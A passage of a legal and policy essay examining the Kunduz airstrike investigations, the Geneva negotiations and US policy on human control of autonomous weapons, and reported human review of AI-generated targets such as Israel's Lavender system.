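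Klein never spoke to the informant. A captain passed Klein's questions to an interpreter, who put them to the informant by phone. They asked at least seven times before the strike, and each time the informant replied that only insurgents were there. The captain rated the informant as usually reliable, the highest rating he had given an Afghan source, though he told Klein that nobody could be completely sure of a source.

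The informant's description of the sandbank, the stuck tankers and the vehicles brought to free them matched the video. This was good evidence that he knew what was happening at the river, but it did not show who the people there were. The prosecutor noted that Taliban fighters dressed like civilians, so even the pilots could not have told them apart. Klein therefore had one source on whether civilians were present.

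Asking that informant again could reveal whether anyone new had arrived, which was Klein's purpose, but it could not correct a mistake he kept making. Suppose, for illustration, that an informant is wrong about civilians one time in five. Seven such informants who erred independently would all be wrong about once in 78,000 cases, but one informant asked seven times might still be wrong every time in one case out of five. Ten minutes after the bombs fell, the same man reported about 70 dead and again said that none were civilians.

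Klein limited the attack. The pilots suggested 2,000-pound bombs, but he chose the smallest available, with delayed fuses, to protect a farm 250 metres away. He also rejected their suggestion to fire on people as they fled. But he refused their recommendation to fly low over the sandbank first to scatter the crowd. He reasoned that the people had been hearing aircraft for hours without leaving, and that insurgents had ignored low passes before.

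### Counting the dead

Nobody has established how many people died.

| Origin of the estimate | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that German soldiers found at the site | 12 or 13 | No figure |
| Afghan government commission | 99, including 30 civilians | 20 |
| List supplied to the UN mission in Afghanistan | 109 | 33 |
| The UN mission's annual report | 74 civilians | No figure |
| List by a lawyer for the victims | 113 | 7 |

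The prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, far more of them Taliban than civilians. He counted 30 to 50 people on the video just before the bombs fell, and found only about 50 names that appeared on all the lists. He distrusted the lists because they relied on interviews with villagers, who were unlikely to describe dead relatives as Taliban and might have hoped for money. But he accepted that the video could have missed people under the vehicles or outside the picture. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports 142 deaths, which is also the number of dead and injured combined on the UN mission's list. Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, without accepting liability.

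An early inspection might have settled more of this. German soldiers reached the river almost eleven hours after the strike, by which time local people had taken the bodies away. Soldiers leaving the base at night would have risked an ambush. ISAF's rules also did not strictly require an immediate inspection on the ground if no civilian casualties were expected, so Klein's belief that no civilians were present meant that the check most likely to prove him wrong was not strictly required.

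### The criminal case

The Generalbundesanwalt had to decide whether Klein and his air controller had committed a crime. The relevant war crime under German law requires an attacker to expect with certainty that the attack will cause excessive harm to civilians. Klein said he had expected no such harm, and the prosecutor found him credible. A few hours before the attack, Klein had called off a strike on a disabled German truck because a building stood 65 metres from it. The other three people in the command post had also believed that only insurgents were at the river, although they had relied on the same informant.

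Carelessness, however serious, was not enough for that offence. Murder raised the issue of care more directly. The prosecutor concluded that Klein's order met the definition of murder because he had intentionally killed people with a weapon dangerous to the public. Klein's defence was that IHL permitted the attack.

The prosecutor treated everyone killed who was not a Taliban fighter as a protected civilian, including villagers who had helped with the tankers. But he thought Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were present, because it was almost 2 am during Ramadan, the nearest village was 850 metres away, armed insurgents held the tankers, and the informant had ruled out civilians. A father of two of the victims later argued that Ramadan was instead a reason to expect civilians, because many people were out that night, but an appeal court said he had not supported his claims with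 suitable evidence.

The prosecutor found that no further feasible precautions were available in time. A drone would have taken too long to arrive, and Klein had too few troops for a ground attack. He added that the strike would have been proportionate even if Klein had expected several dozen civilian deaths. In his view, only an obvious excess breaches the proportionality rule, such as destroying a village with hundreds of inhabitants to hit one fighter. His decision did not depend on this point, but his reasoning shows how much discretion he thought the law left a commander.

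He did not determine the number of victims, which he thought did not show what Klein had believed. He also did not rule on whether Klein had broken ISAF's rules.

### The claim for compensation

The father, Abdul Hanan, had lost sons aged 12 and 8. He and a woman who had lost her husband sued Germany for compensation, as *Correspondents’ Reports* (2016) records. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected their claim on 6 October 2016.

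Two of the court's reasons would have defeated the claim however careless Klein had been. Individuals cannot normally claim damages directly under international law for a breach of IHL, and German law on state liability does not cover harm the armed forces do to foreigners in a conflict abroad. The court had left the second point open in an earlier case over a NATO air raid on the Serbian town of Varvarin.

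The court held that the claim would have failed anyway because Klein had not culpably breached IHL. It accepted the lower courts' findings that he had taken all feasible precautions and, judged objectively, could not have foreseen that civilians were at the river. This objective standard is closer to the test in *Vaughan v. Menlove* than the prosecutor's question about what Klein believed was. The court did not decide whether claimants could sue Germany for operations under NATO command.

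The exclusion of foreign victims may matter more for later cases than the finding about Klein. American judges could work out what care required at railway crossings and on barges because injured people brought claims. If foreign victims' claims against the German armed forces fail before a court examines the precautions, German civil courts will have few chances to decide what care requires in an air strike.

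### Hanan v. Germany

Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated the strike properly. He did not ask the court to decide whether the strike was lawful. In *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber first held that it could hear the complaint, because Germany alone had the power to prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes and both IHL and German law obliged it to investigate. Three judges disagreed with this part of the ruling.

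All 17 judges agreed that the investigation had been adequate. Everyone had known from the start how Hanan's sons died and that Klein had ordered the strike. The main open question was what he had believed when he ordered it. The radio recordings and thermal images supported his account, and nobody could have tampered with them.

The European Court of Human Rights did find faults in the investigation. Klein had taken part in some of the first interviews, although the inquiry concerned his own conduct. Only soldiers under his command had made the first visit to the site. The prosecutor had closed the case without hearing Hanan, four days after he filed a criminal complaint. The judges thought none of this had affected the evidence about Klein's state of mind, and they excused the failure to establish the number of victims on similar grounds.

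In its statement *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR welcomed the duty to investigate but called the outcome disappointing. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) found the court's view of the investigation unconvincing.

The judges' reasoning was sound on the war crime, since villagers could not have testified to what Klein believed. But the murder charge also depended on what a reasonable commander should have expected. Villagers could have said whether people used the ford at night, or whether the Taliban had shared out stolen fuel before. Their answers might have shown that a well-informed commander would have expected civilians, or might have confirmed Klein's view.

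### Military rules and the law of war

The German parliament's own inquiry, which ended in October 2011, found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated ISAF's rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. It concluded that the strike was not proportionate and that he should not have ordered it. But it called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

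Klein departed most clearly from procedure in how he obtained the aircraft. ISAF headquarters told the air controller that it would send replacement aircraft only if the Germans declared "troops in contact". No German soldier was near the river. Klein made the declaration anyway, on the basis that the tankers and the armed men were an imminent threat, and he assumed that headquarters understood this. The jets arrived four minutes after headquarters received the message.

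"Troops in contact" was a control requirement that relied on a statement from the officer it was meant to restrain. It was easy to apply, and the radio record made it easy to check afterwards, but it failed on the night of the strike. Whether Klein broke the rule depends on whether ISAF's definition covered an imminent threat, and the prosecutor left that definition out of the public version of his decision.

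The Generalbundesanwalt considered any breach of the rules of engagement irrelevant. The rules were internal orders that ISAF kept secret. They protected Afghan civilians more than IHL required because ISAF wanted a lasting political settlement. A state does not change the law by choosing to do less than it allows. American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but no legislature had enacted these rules.

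If every breach of a strict internal rule were also a breach of IHL, armies would have an incentive to write looser rules, which is a good practical reason to keep the two separate. But a breach of an internal rule is still relevant under IHL. If an army's own rules require a precaution, its planners presumably thought soldiers could usually take it, which is evidence that it was feasible. A commander could still show that it was impossible on a particular night.

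Separating the rules from the law also leaves their enforcement to the army. The German government told the European Court of Human Rights that a preliminary disciplinary inquiry had found nothing to reproach Klein for. DW's *German not liable for 2009 airstrike* (2016) describes him as a general.

### Three controls that might have stopped the strike

The public version of the prosecutor's decision also omits his list of the rules Klein allegedly broke. Neither that decision nor the Grand Chamber's summary of the parliamentary inquiry states whether ISAF required a second source, approval from a higher commander or a warning pass. Each of these possible requirements can still be compared with what happened that night.

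A rule requiring two sources would have had to specify two independent sources on whether civilians were present, because Klein could otherwise have counted the video as the second. Klein did look for more information, but his staff had none and could not reach the Afghan security coordination centre, which he wanted to ask where friendly forces were. Under a strict rule he would have had to wait, at the risk that the insurgents would free the tankers or that he would lose his aircraft. The tankers had by then been stuck for more than seven hours, which suggests that some delay was tolerable, though the insurgents were draining them to make them lighter.

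Approval by a higher commander would have brought in someone with less at stake than Klein, whose own base was under threat. Klein's superior, the German brigadier-general in charge of ISAF's northern region, might well have questioned the claim of "troops in contact". But he would have judged the target from the same informant and video, much as an officer asked to approve an AI-generated target may see only the data that produced it. Hearing that the informant had ruled out civilians seven times might have reassured him.

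A warning pass had the advantage of not depending on the informant. The aircraft were overhead, the pilots had offered to make one, and the tankers could not drive away. A compulsory pass would have taken little time and given the villagers a chance to run.

The arguments against the pass are hard to reconcile. Klein refused it because he expected the people at the river to stay, while the prosecutor excused the lack of a warning partly because a warning might have let the Taliban fighters escape. A warning would not have spoiled the attack if everyone stayed, and if the fighters fled, some of the villagers would probably have fled too. Klein also described the tankers as his main target and said he had not aimed to kill as many fighters as possible. A warning would have done little to hinder an attack on the tankers, although it could have let several Taliban leaders get away.

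Such a rule would be too rigid if it applied to every attack. A low-flying aircraft can come under fire, and a warning defeats the purpose of attacking people who can leave. A rule limited to immobile targets with unidentified people around them would have covered Kunduz and avoided most of those problems.

### What the commander knew

All three legal reviews assessed Klein's order by what he knew or could have known when he gave it. Germany had emphasised this principle in a declaration when it ratified the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and many other states did the same. A commander has to decide with incomplete information and under pressure, sometimes when waiting would endanger his own soldiers. If courts judged commanders by results, they would punish some for bad luck and let reckless ones go free when their bombs happened to miss everyone.

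The Generalbundesanwalt accepted that civilian harm counts against a commander who fails to carry out feasible reconnaissance that would have revealed it. But the standard is hard to fail when prosecutors and courts are lenient at every step. Klein's belief that no civilians were present was a defence to the war crimes charge, and it also weakened the case for a warning. The prosecutor considered further reconnaissance briefly, based on what was available in the time Klein thought he had. Even if Klein had expected civilians, the test of obvious excess would still have protected him. The UN mission reported that the presence of many civilians that night "should have been apparent".

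Much of this leniency suits a criminal trial, where a person's liberty is at stake, but it is harder to justify in a claim for compensation against a state, where nobody risks prison. The Federal Court of Justice could have examined the precautions more strictly than the prosecutor had, but it accepted the lower courts' findings and barred most future claims of this kind.

The standard could still become more demanding with experience. The prosecutor wrote that commanders in comparable situations would have to take into account that civilians had been at the river, contrary to Klein's expectation. An officer who now sees a crowd around a stranded tanker at night would find it harder to say that nobody could have expected villagers to be in it.

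## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the US directive

Colonel Klein watched the tankers on a screen, sent questions to an informant and chose the bombs himself. With an autonomous weapon, people make most of those decisions earlier. A commander decides what kinds of target the weapon may strike, where and for how long. The weapon then finds and hits targets on its own, perhaps hours later.

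Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). One of the CCW's protocols is the 1980 landmine treaty that defines feasible precautions. CCW states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Most of these states want the law to require human control over autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers a duty of judgement and care.

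### Meaningful human control and Directive 3000.09

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The word "meaningful" matters because even a soldier who fires whenever a light comes on has some control over the weapon. But the phrase doesn't specify what else the soldier needs, which might be a view of the target, time to question it or a way to recall the weapon. Governments could therefore agree on the phrase even though they would have argued over any specific requirement.

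The Pentagon had already taken a different approach. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets policy for American weapons with autonomous functions. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people often use to sum up the directive, concerns only the design of the weapon.

| Part of the directive | What it requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
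| Design | Designers must build weapons so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force | Control requirement in the form of a standard |
| Use | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war | Care standard |
| Testing | Developers must verify the system and test it under realistic conditions | Control requirement |
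| Senior review | Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment | Control requirement in the form of a rule |

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that American diplomats say this is deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. Two engineering teams could read the design clause and build quite different controls.

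The senior review is much easier to carry out and to check, because officials either signed or did not. But they approve a type of weapon, not a target, so an official who approves a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) will not see the place it strikes months later. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, which is when commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon.

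The operator's duty of appropriate care applies to every use, but it gives the operator little guidance. Learned Hand could draw on a century of decisions about absent bargees to explain what care required, but operators of autonomous weapons have no comparable body of cases.

The United States included the same duty in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023 and which dozens of states have endorsed. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, military personnel should exercise appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use AI. The declaration also recommends safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so even the text the United States prefers does not rely on care alone.

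Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency report relaying a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 version was therefore still in force when American diplomats negotiated the Geneva text that summer.

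### The measures in the December 2025 draft

In 2016 the CCW states created a Group of Governmental Experts to work on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the states instructed the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks.

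The November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the chair's work on this concept as related to its own demand for meaningful human control. However, "meaningful" requires the control to be real, while "context-appropriate" requires it to suit the situation, a test that a commander under pressure can apply more generously.

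By December 2025 the prohibition had softened. In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. The text kept an outright ban on using weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires.

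The list was the most concrete account of human control that the talks had produced. Suppose a unit sends a group of drones into a valley to destroy armoured vehicles. The draft contains no figures, so those in the table are invented.

| Measure in the draft | What the unit would do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations | Name the commander, and have a person assess the planned attack | Orders and legal advice |
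| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Allow four strikes on armoured vehicles within 90 minutes and 12 square kilometres | Settings loaded before launch |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Prevent the drones from adding lorries to their targets, even if they learn in flight that lorries carry ammunition | Software tests |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself | Recall the drones by radio, or have them shut down after 90 minutes | A trial flight |
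| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Program the valley as a boundary and exclude all civilian vehicles | Settings and trials |

None of these measures calls for a person to approve each strike. The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target "without intervention by a human operator", so a weapon that waited for approval would fall outside the description. Under the draft, people set limits in advance, and a supervisor is optional because the weapon may deactivate itself in place of having a human off switch. Self-deactivation makes sense where an enemy can jam the radio link, but a state could then follow the recommendation with nobody supervising the weapon.

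Unlike a duty of care, limits contain the damage even when nobody knows how reliable the weapon is. A weapon limited to four strikes can hit at most four wrong targets. If it misidentifies one target in 20 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 19 per cent over four strikes and 87 per cent over forty. Under a duty of care alone, the commander would have to estimate the error rate before deciding how many strikes to allow.

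Short missions also reduce the danger that the facts change after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes compliance with IHL, gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore recommends restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are unlikely to pass into civilian use between launch and impact.

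This restriction would have ruled out an autonomous strike at Kunduz. The tankers were making a delivery for a civilian supplier and became a target only because of their capture and possible use. The limits on area and time would not have helped, because the tankers were stuck on a sandbank and the difficulty was who stood around them.

At Mekele, a perimeter in the release computer that blocked drops more than a kilometre from the airport might have spared the Ayder neighbourhood, some seven kilometres away. But the claims commission suspected that someone had loaded the same wrong data into two computers, and if the same person had programmed the perimeter from that data, it would have been in the wrong place too. An independent check on the settings is therefore more useful than another setting, but the draft left such checks to each army.

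The draft also set no ceilings. A commander who allowed 500 strikes over a month across an entire province would have limited the number, duration and area. An inspector could confirm that the limits existed but would need another standard to judge whether they were too loose.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The experts discussed the draft from 2 to 6 March 2026. In the debate on the section about human control, the American delegation rejected that term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The proposal replaced a requirement of control with a standard of care.

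American diplomats gave several reasons, according to the Lieber Institute. They argued that IHL already requires human judgment where it matters, when an attacker distinguishes soldiers from civilians, weighs proportionality and takes precautions. They said new thresholds would restrict their forces against enemies who observe no such limits, and that too much attention to technical control over machines could obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators. They also argued that no single threshold could suit both a system that shoots down incoming drones and a loitering munition over a city.

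The last point is serious. If 20 drones approach a ship at 50 metres a second and the ship's radar detects them five kilometres away, the crew has 100 seconds, or five seconds for each drone. A human approver would slow the defence and add little. Holmes's rule that a driver might have to get out of the truck to check for trains failed for a similar reason.

But the December draft didn't require an approver, and it already qualified control with "context-appropriate". The ship's crew could set the system to fire only at incoming drones, only within a few kilometres and only while the threat lasted, and keep a switch to turn it off. The American objection is to constant manual control, which the draft did not demand. The proposal would have removed any expectation that such limits exist.

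In the same session, the ICRC answered that the text should go beyond restating IHL by explaining how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and adding "specific measures that respond to the particular challenges" these weapons raise. Pakistan's delegation argued that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present dangers, not by whether the word already appears in older treaties. According to Varella, many other delegations found the American phrase insufficient to protect civilians.

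In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the September session, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the operational limits, human control over mission parameters and the means of deactivation. It also wanted "human" to qualify both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a government could argue that software that keeps a weapon inside a boundary is enough control.

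The words "good faith" may be a bigger problem than the absence of the word "control". The judges in *Vaughan v. Menlove* and *Galić* both refused to accept honesty as a substitute for reasonable care. If "good faith" qualifies "care" as well as "judgement", an honest but careless commander could meet the American standard while failing the one that international courts already apply. The delegation may have meant only that a commander should be honest as well as careful. But a proposal that relies on existing law being sufficient should not set a lower standard than that law.

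Good faith is also hard to check. Investigators could test Colonel Klein's account against recordings and witnesses, but a commander who sets the parameters for a drone patrol may leave only a settings file, which shows what the commander chose and not why.

The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to American flexibility but doubts that it would last through a long war. It cites Israel's use of the Lavender target-generating system in Gaza as a case where human judgment became nominal. It proposes minimum protocols for human review, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions. These measures would bring back much of what the United States had declined in Geneva.

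### The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

A few weeks before the March session, the Pentagon had the same argument with Anthropic, which supplied it with the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not allow customers to use the model for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" and, when the company refused, designated it a supply-chain risk.

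Anthropic's terms were a control requirement, whereas "any lawful use" left the question of human control to international humanitarian law and the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the designation. Varella reports alleged wording from that agreement under which the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

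The content of the contract's condition depends on the customer, although it sounds like a control requirement. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats deny that IHL requires human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the condition is never met. If the new directive dropped the design requirement, the contract would become weaker even if its wording stayed the same.

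### If machines obeyed the law better

Amodei's objection would no longer apply once the systems became reliable, and neither would many of the objections that diplomats raise in Geneva. But the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that human control has value even if machines obey the law better than people do.

The Kunduz strike gives the argument some support. The German prosecutor thought it would have been proportionate even if Klein had expected several dozen civilian deaths. A machine that applied this reading of the law perfectly could bomb a crowd of villagers without breaking any rule. A person may decline to do what the law permits, as Klein may have done earlier that night when he called off an attack on a disabled truck because a building stood nearby. Nobody established that the law required him to call it off.

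The same night also supports the opposing view, since Klein refused the warning pass his pilots recommended. An army that wants more restraint than IHL requires can write it into orders, as ISAF did, and a machine would follow those orders more consistently than tired officers do. Human mercy is then valuable mainly in situations nobody foresaw when writing the orders.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that machines attack unlawfully in 10 cases out of 1,000 and people in 30. Replacing the machines with people would cause 20 more unlawful attacks. Judged by harm alone, this is worthwhile only if people also call off more than 20 lawful attacks of similar severity that the machines would have carried out. Nobody has measured either number, so it remains possible, as Hua warns, that compulsory human control would lead to more deaths.

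The calculation treats control as a choice between human and machine decisions. A limit on duration or area doesn't return the decision on each target to a person, so it doesn't lead to the 30 unlawful attacks. It still lets people reconsider, because the weapon stops when its time runs out and someone must decide whether to send it again. Shany and Shereshevsky's conclusion is therefore easier to defend for limits and off switches than for requiring a person to approve every strike.

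Some people would reject the count altogether because they believe a human being should answer for a decision to kill, regardless of error rates. That view requires a person who understood the decision well enough to answer for it.

### From the July draft to the September report

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and set out measures in four sub-paragraphs, while paragraph 39(c) required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC called the measures in paragraph 36 practical guidance and urged states to keep their detail. It regretted that the draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature and did not ban weapons that target people.

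The group met again from 31 August and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, according to the Washington Post's account in IANS. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries.

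| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |
| Traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Part of the measure on command | Part of the measure on command | Removed |
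| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without a human | Only a human may change them | In paragraph 36(d) when the final day's talks paused |

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the official report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The new word order in paragraph 36 appears in delegations' statements during the session. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted "control and human judgment" because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for wording that needed no such explanation.

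Acheson (2026) records in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in an online consultation in January noticed that the December draft lacked the words about predictability and traceability. The July draft included them, but the September report did not. The final text is therefore much weaker on these points than the July draft, but no weaker than the December draft. It also omits ethical considerations, which both drafts included.

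In den Bosch told a preparatory committee the following week that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. An army can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, so part of the deleted requirement is still implied. But the word "reliable" would have given engineers a property to test. If a weapon made no errors in 299 independent trials, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate under those conditions was below 1 per cent. The draft did not set a threshold, but it would have obliged states to consider one.

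The loss of traceability is more serious. In the Mekele and Knin cases, judges had to infer what attackers had aimed at because the records were missing, incomplete or in code. A traceable weapon would keep a record of the data that led it to a target. American diplomats argue that accountability must rest with commanders and operators, but investigators need that record to tell a commander's bad order from a software fault.

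The Post reported that the two delegations also removed a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This provision was the closest the talks came to establishing a human approver, and it would have mattered most for software that proposes targets to people. According to an earlier Post report, American forces found almost 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds to review each target.

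According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript, Austria complained to the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result" and said that every delegation had made difficult concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

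### Which weapons and what duties

Any duty in the report applies only to weapons that fit its description of an autonomous weapon. That description, in paragraph 25, covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without help from its operator.

Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood this paragraph to depend on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. Personnel make the selection if they choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, but the weapon makes it if they name only a category. The same drone can therefore be selecting targets when ordered to destroy "tanks" but not when ordered to destroy "the six tanks at the bridge".

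In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari examines a difficulty created by the word "capable". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final wording covers components "operating together". In a network where any of several sensors might find a target and any of several weapons might strike it, the combination changes from one attack to the next, so a lawyer reviewing the weapon beforehand may not know which parts belong to it.

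It is equally uncertain how much paragraph 36 adds to existing law. In a statement before the adoption, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, Turkey also understands the text's "must" clauses to reflect only obligations that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that treaty's duties, such as those in Article 57, as treaty obligations.

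A statement by one government does not bind the others, and Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d) is reasonable, since any limit set in advance leaves the weapon some freedom within it. But if the words create no new standard, a state that already considers its practice lawful has no reason to change it. Russia went further at the preparatory committee, agreeing that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but saying that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. On that view, a state could endorse human control and still choose an arrangement that no other state would recognise as control.

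### Two more years of talks

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By then, according to Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In March, just over 70 had backed negotiations based on the draft.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia maintained IHL already governs the technology. The 128 member states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

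Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and again called for binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control". The group will recommend a legal form when it finishes, and any member state can reject that recommendation under the consensus rule.

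## Human approval in seconds: target lists and insurance denials

The provision on human review of AI-identified targets, which American and Russian delegates reportedly removed from the Geneva report, would not necessarily have required the review to be thorough. An Israeli intelligence officer has described approving targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds each, and doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Both practices would have satisfied a law that required only human approval.

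### Lavender

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military and its critics disagree about what it does. The critics' account comes mainly from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who worked with AI targeting during the war.

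According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Four of the officers said the system flagged about 37,000 people.

In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a commander, find his address and establish when he was home. That was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, and this procedure was too slow for a list of tens of thousands.

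About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. A report archived by the AI Incident Database gives the same figure and adds that the intelligence unit had adjusted the algorithm before the test. According to Abraham's sources, the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them.

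For suspected junior members, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. Officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because neither group has women in its military wing. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". An assessment of civilian harm followed, but two sources said the army had already decided to permit up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

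Checking that the voice was male could not catch the mistake that B. considered the most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. B. could have listened for much longer and still approved the wrong person.

If one selection in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. This is only a rough estimate. A test of 300 names, for example, would measure a 10 per cent error rate to within about three and a half percentage points either way, which is precise enough for this purpose. But the test measured Lavender at one threshold, and B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days when they ran short of targets. A lower threshold would normally produce more mistakes. The 37,000 was also the peak number of people flagged, not the number attacked.

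Going by B.'s own numbers, workload does not seem to fully explain the 20 seconds. Sixty targets at that speed take 20 minutes, though he no doubt had other work. Spending five minutes on each of the 37,000 would have taken about 3,100 hours, or three days for 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts. At an hour each, the same analysts would have needed a month. Nobody has published the real number of analysts, and verifying one man's identity might take far longer than an hour. Even so, the army seems to have had some choice about how much checking to do.

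Two of the officers defended that choice. One thought a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves some weight, since grief and anger can distort judgment. But he compared the machine with an angry soldier, when the army could also have paired the machine with an analyst who had time to disagree with its output.

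The duty to take feasible precautions would require more than a quick check of the target's sex. An attacker who knows how a source usually goes wrong should check for that error, which here meant finding out who was carrying the phone. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of systems like Lavender into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Each stage needs a different check. A lawyer can say whether a civil defence worker employed by Hamas is a lawful target, an analyst can examine the evidence about a particular man, and someone has to confirm that he is in the house before it is bombed. Abraham reports that the target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb hit.

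### The Israeli military's reply

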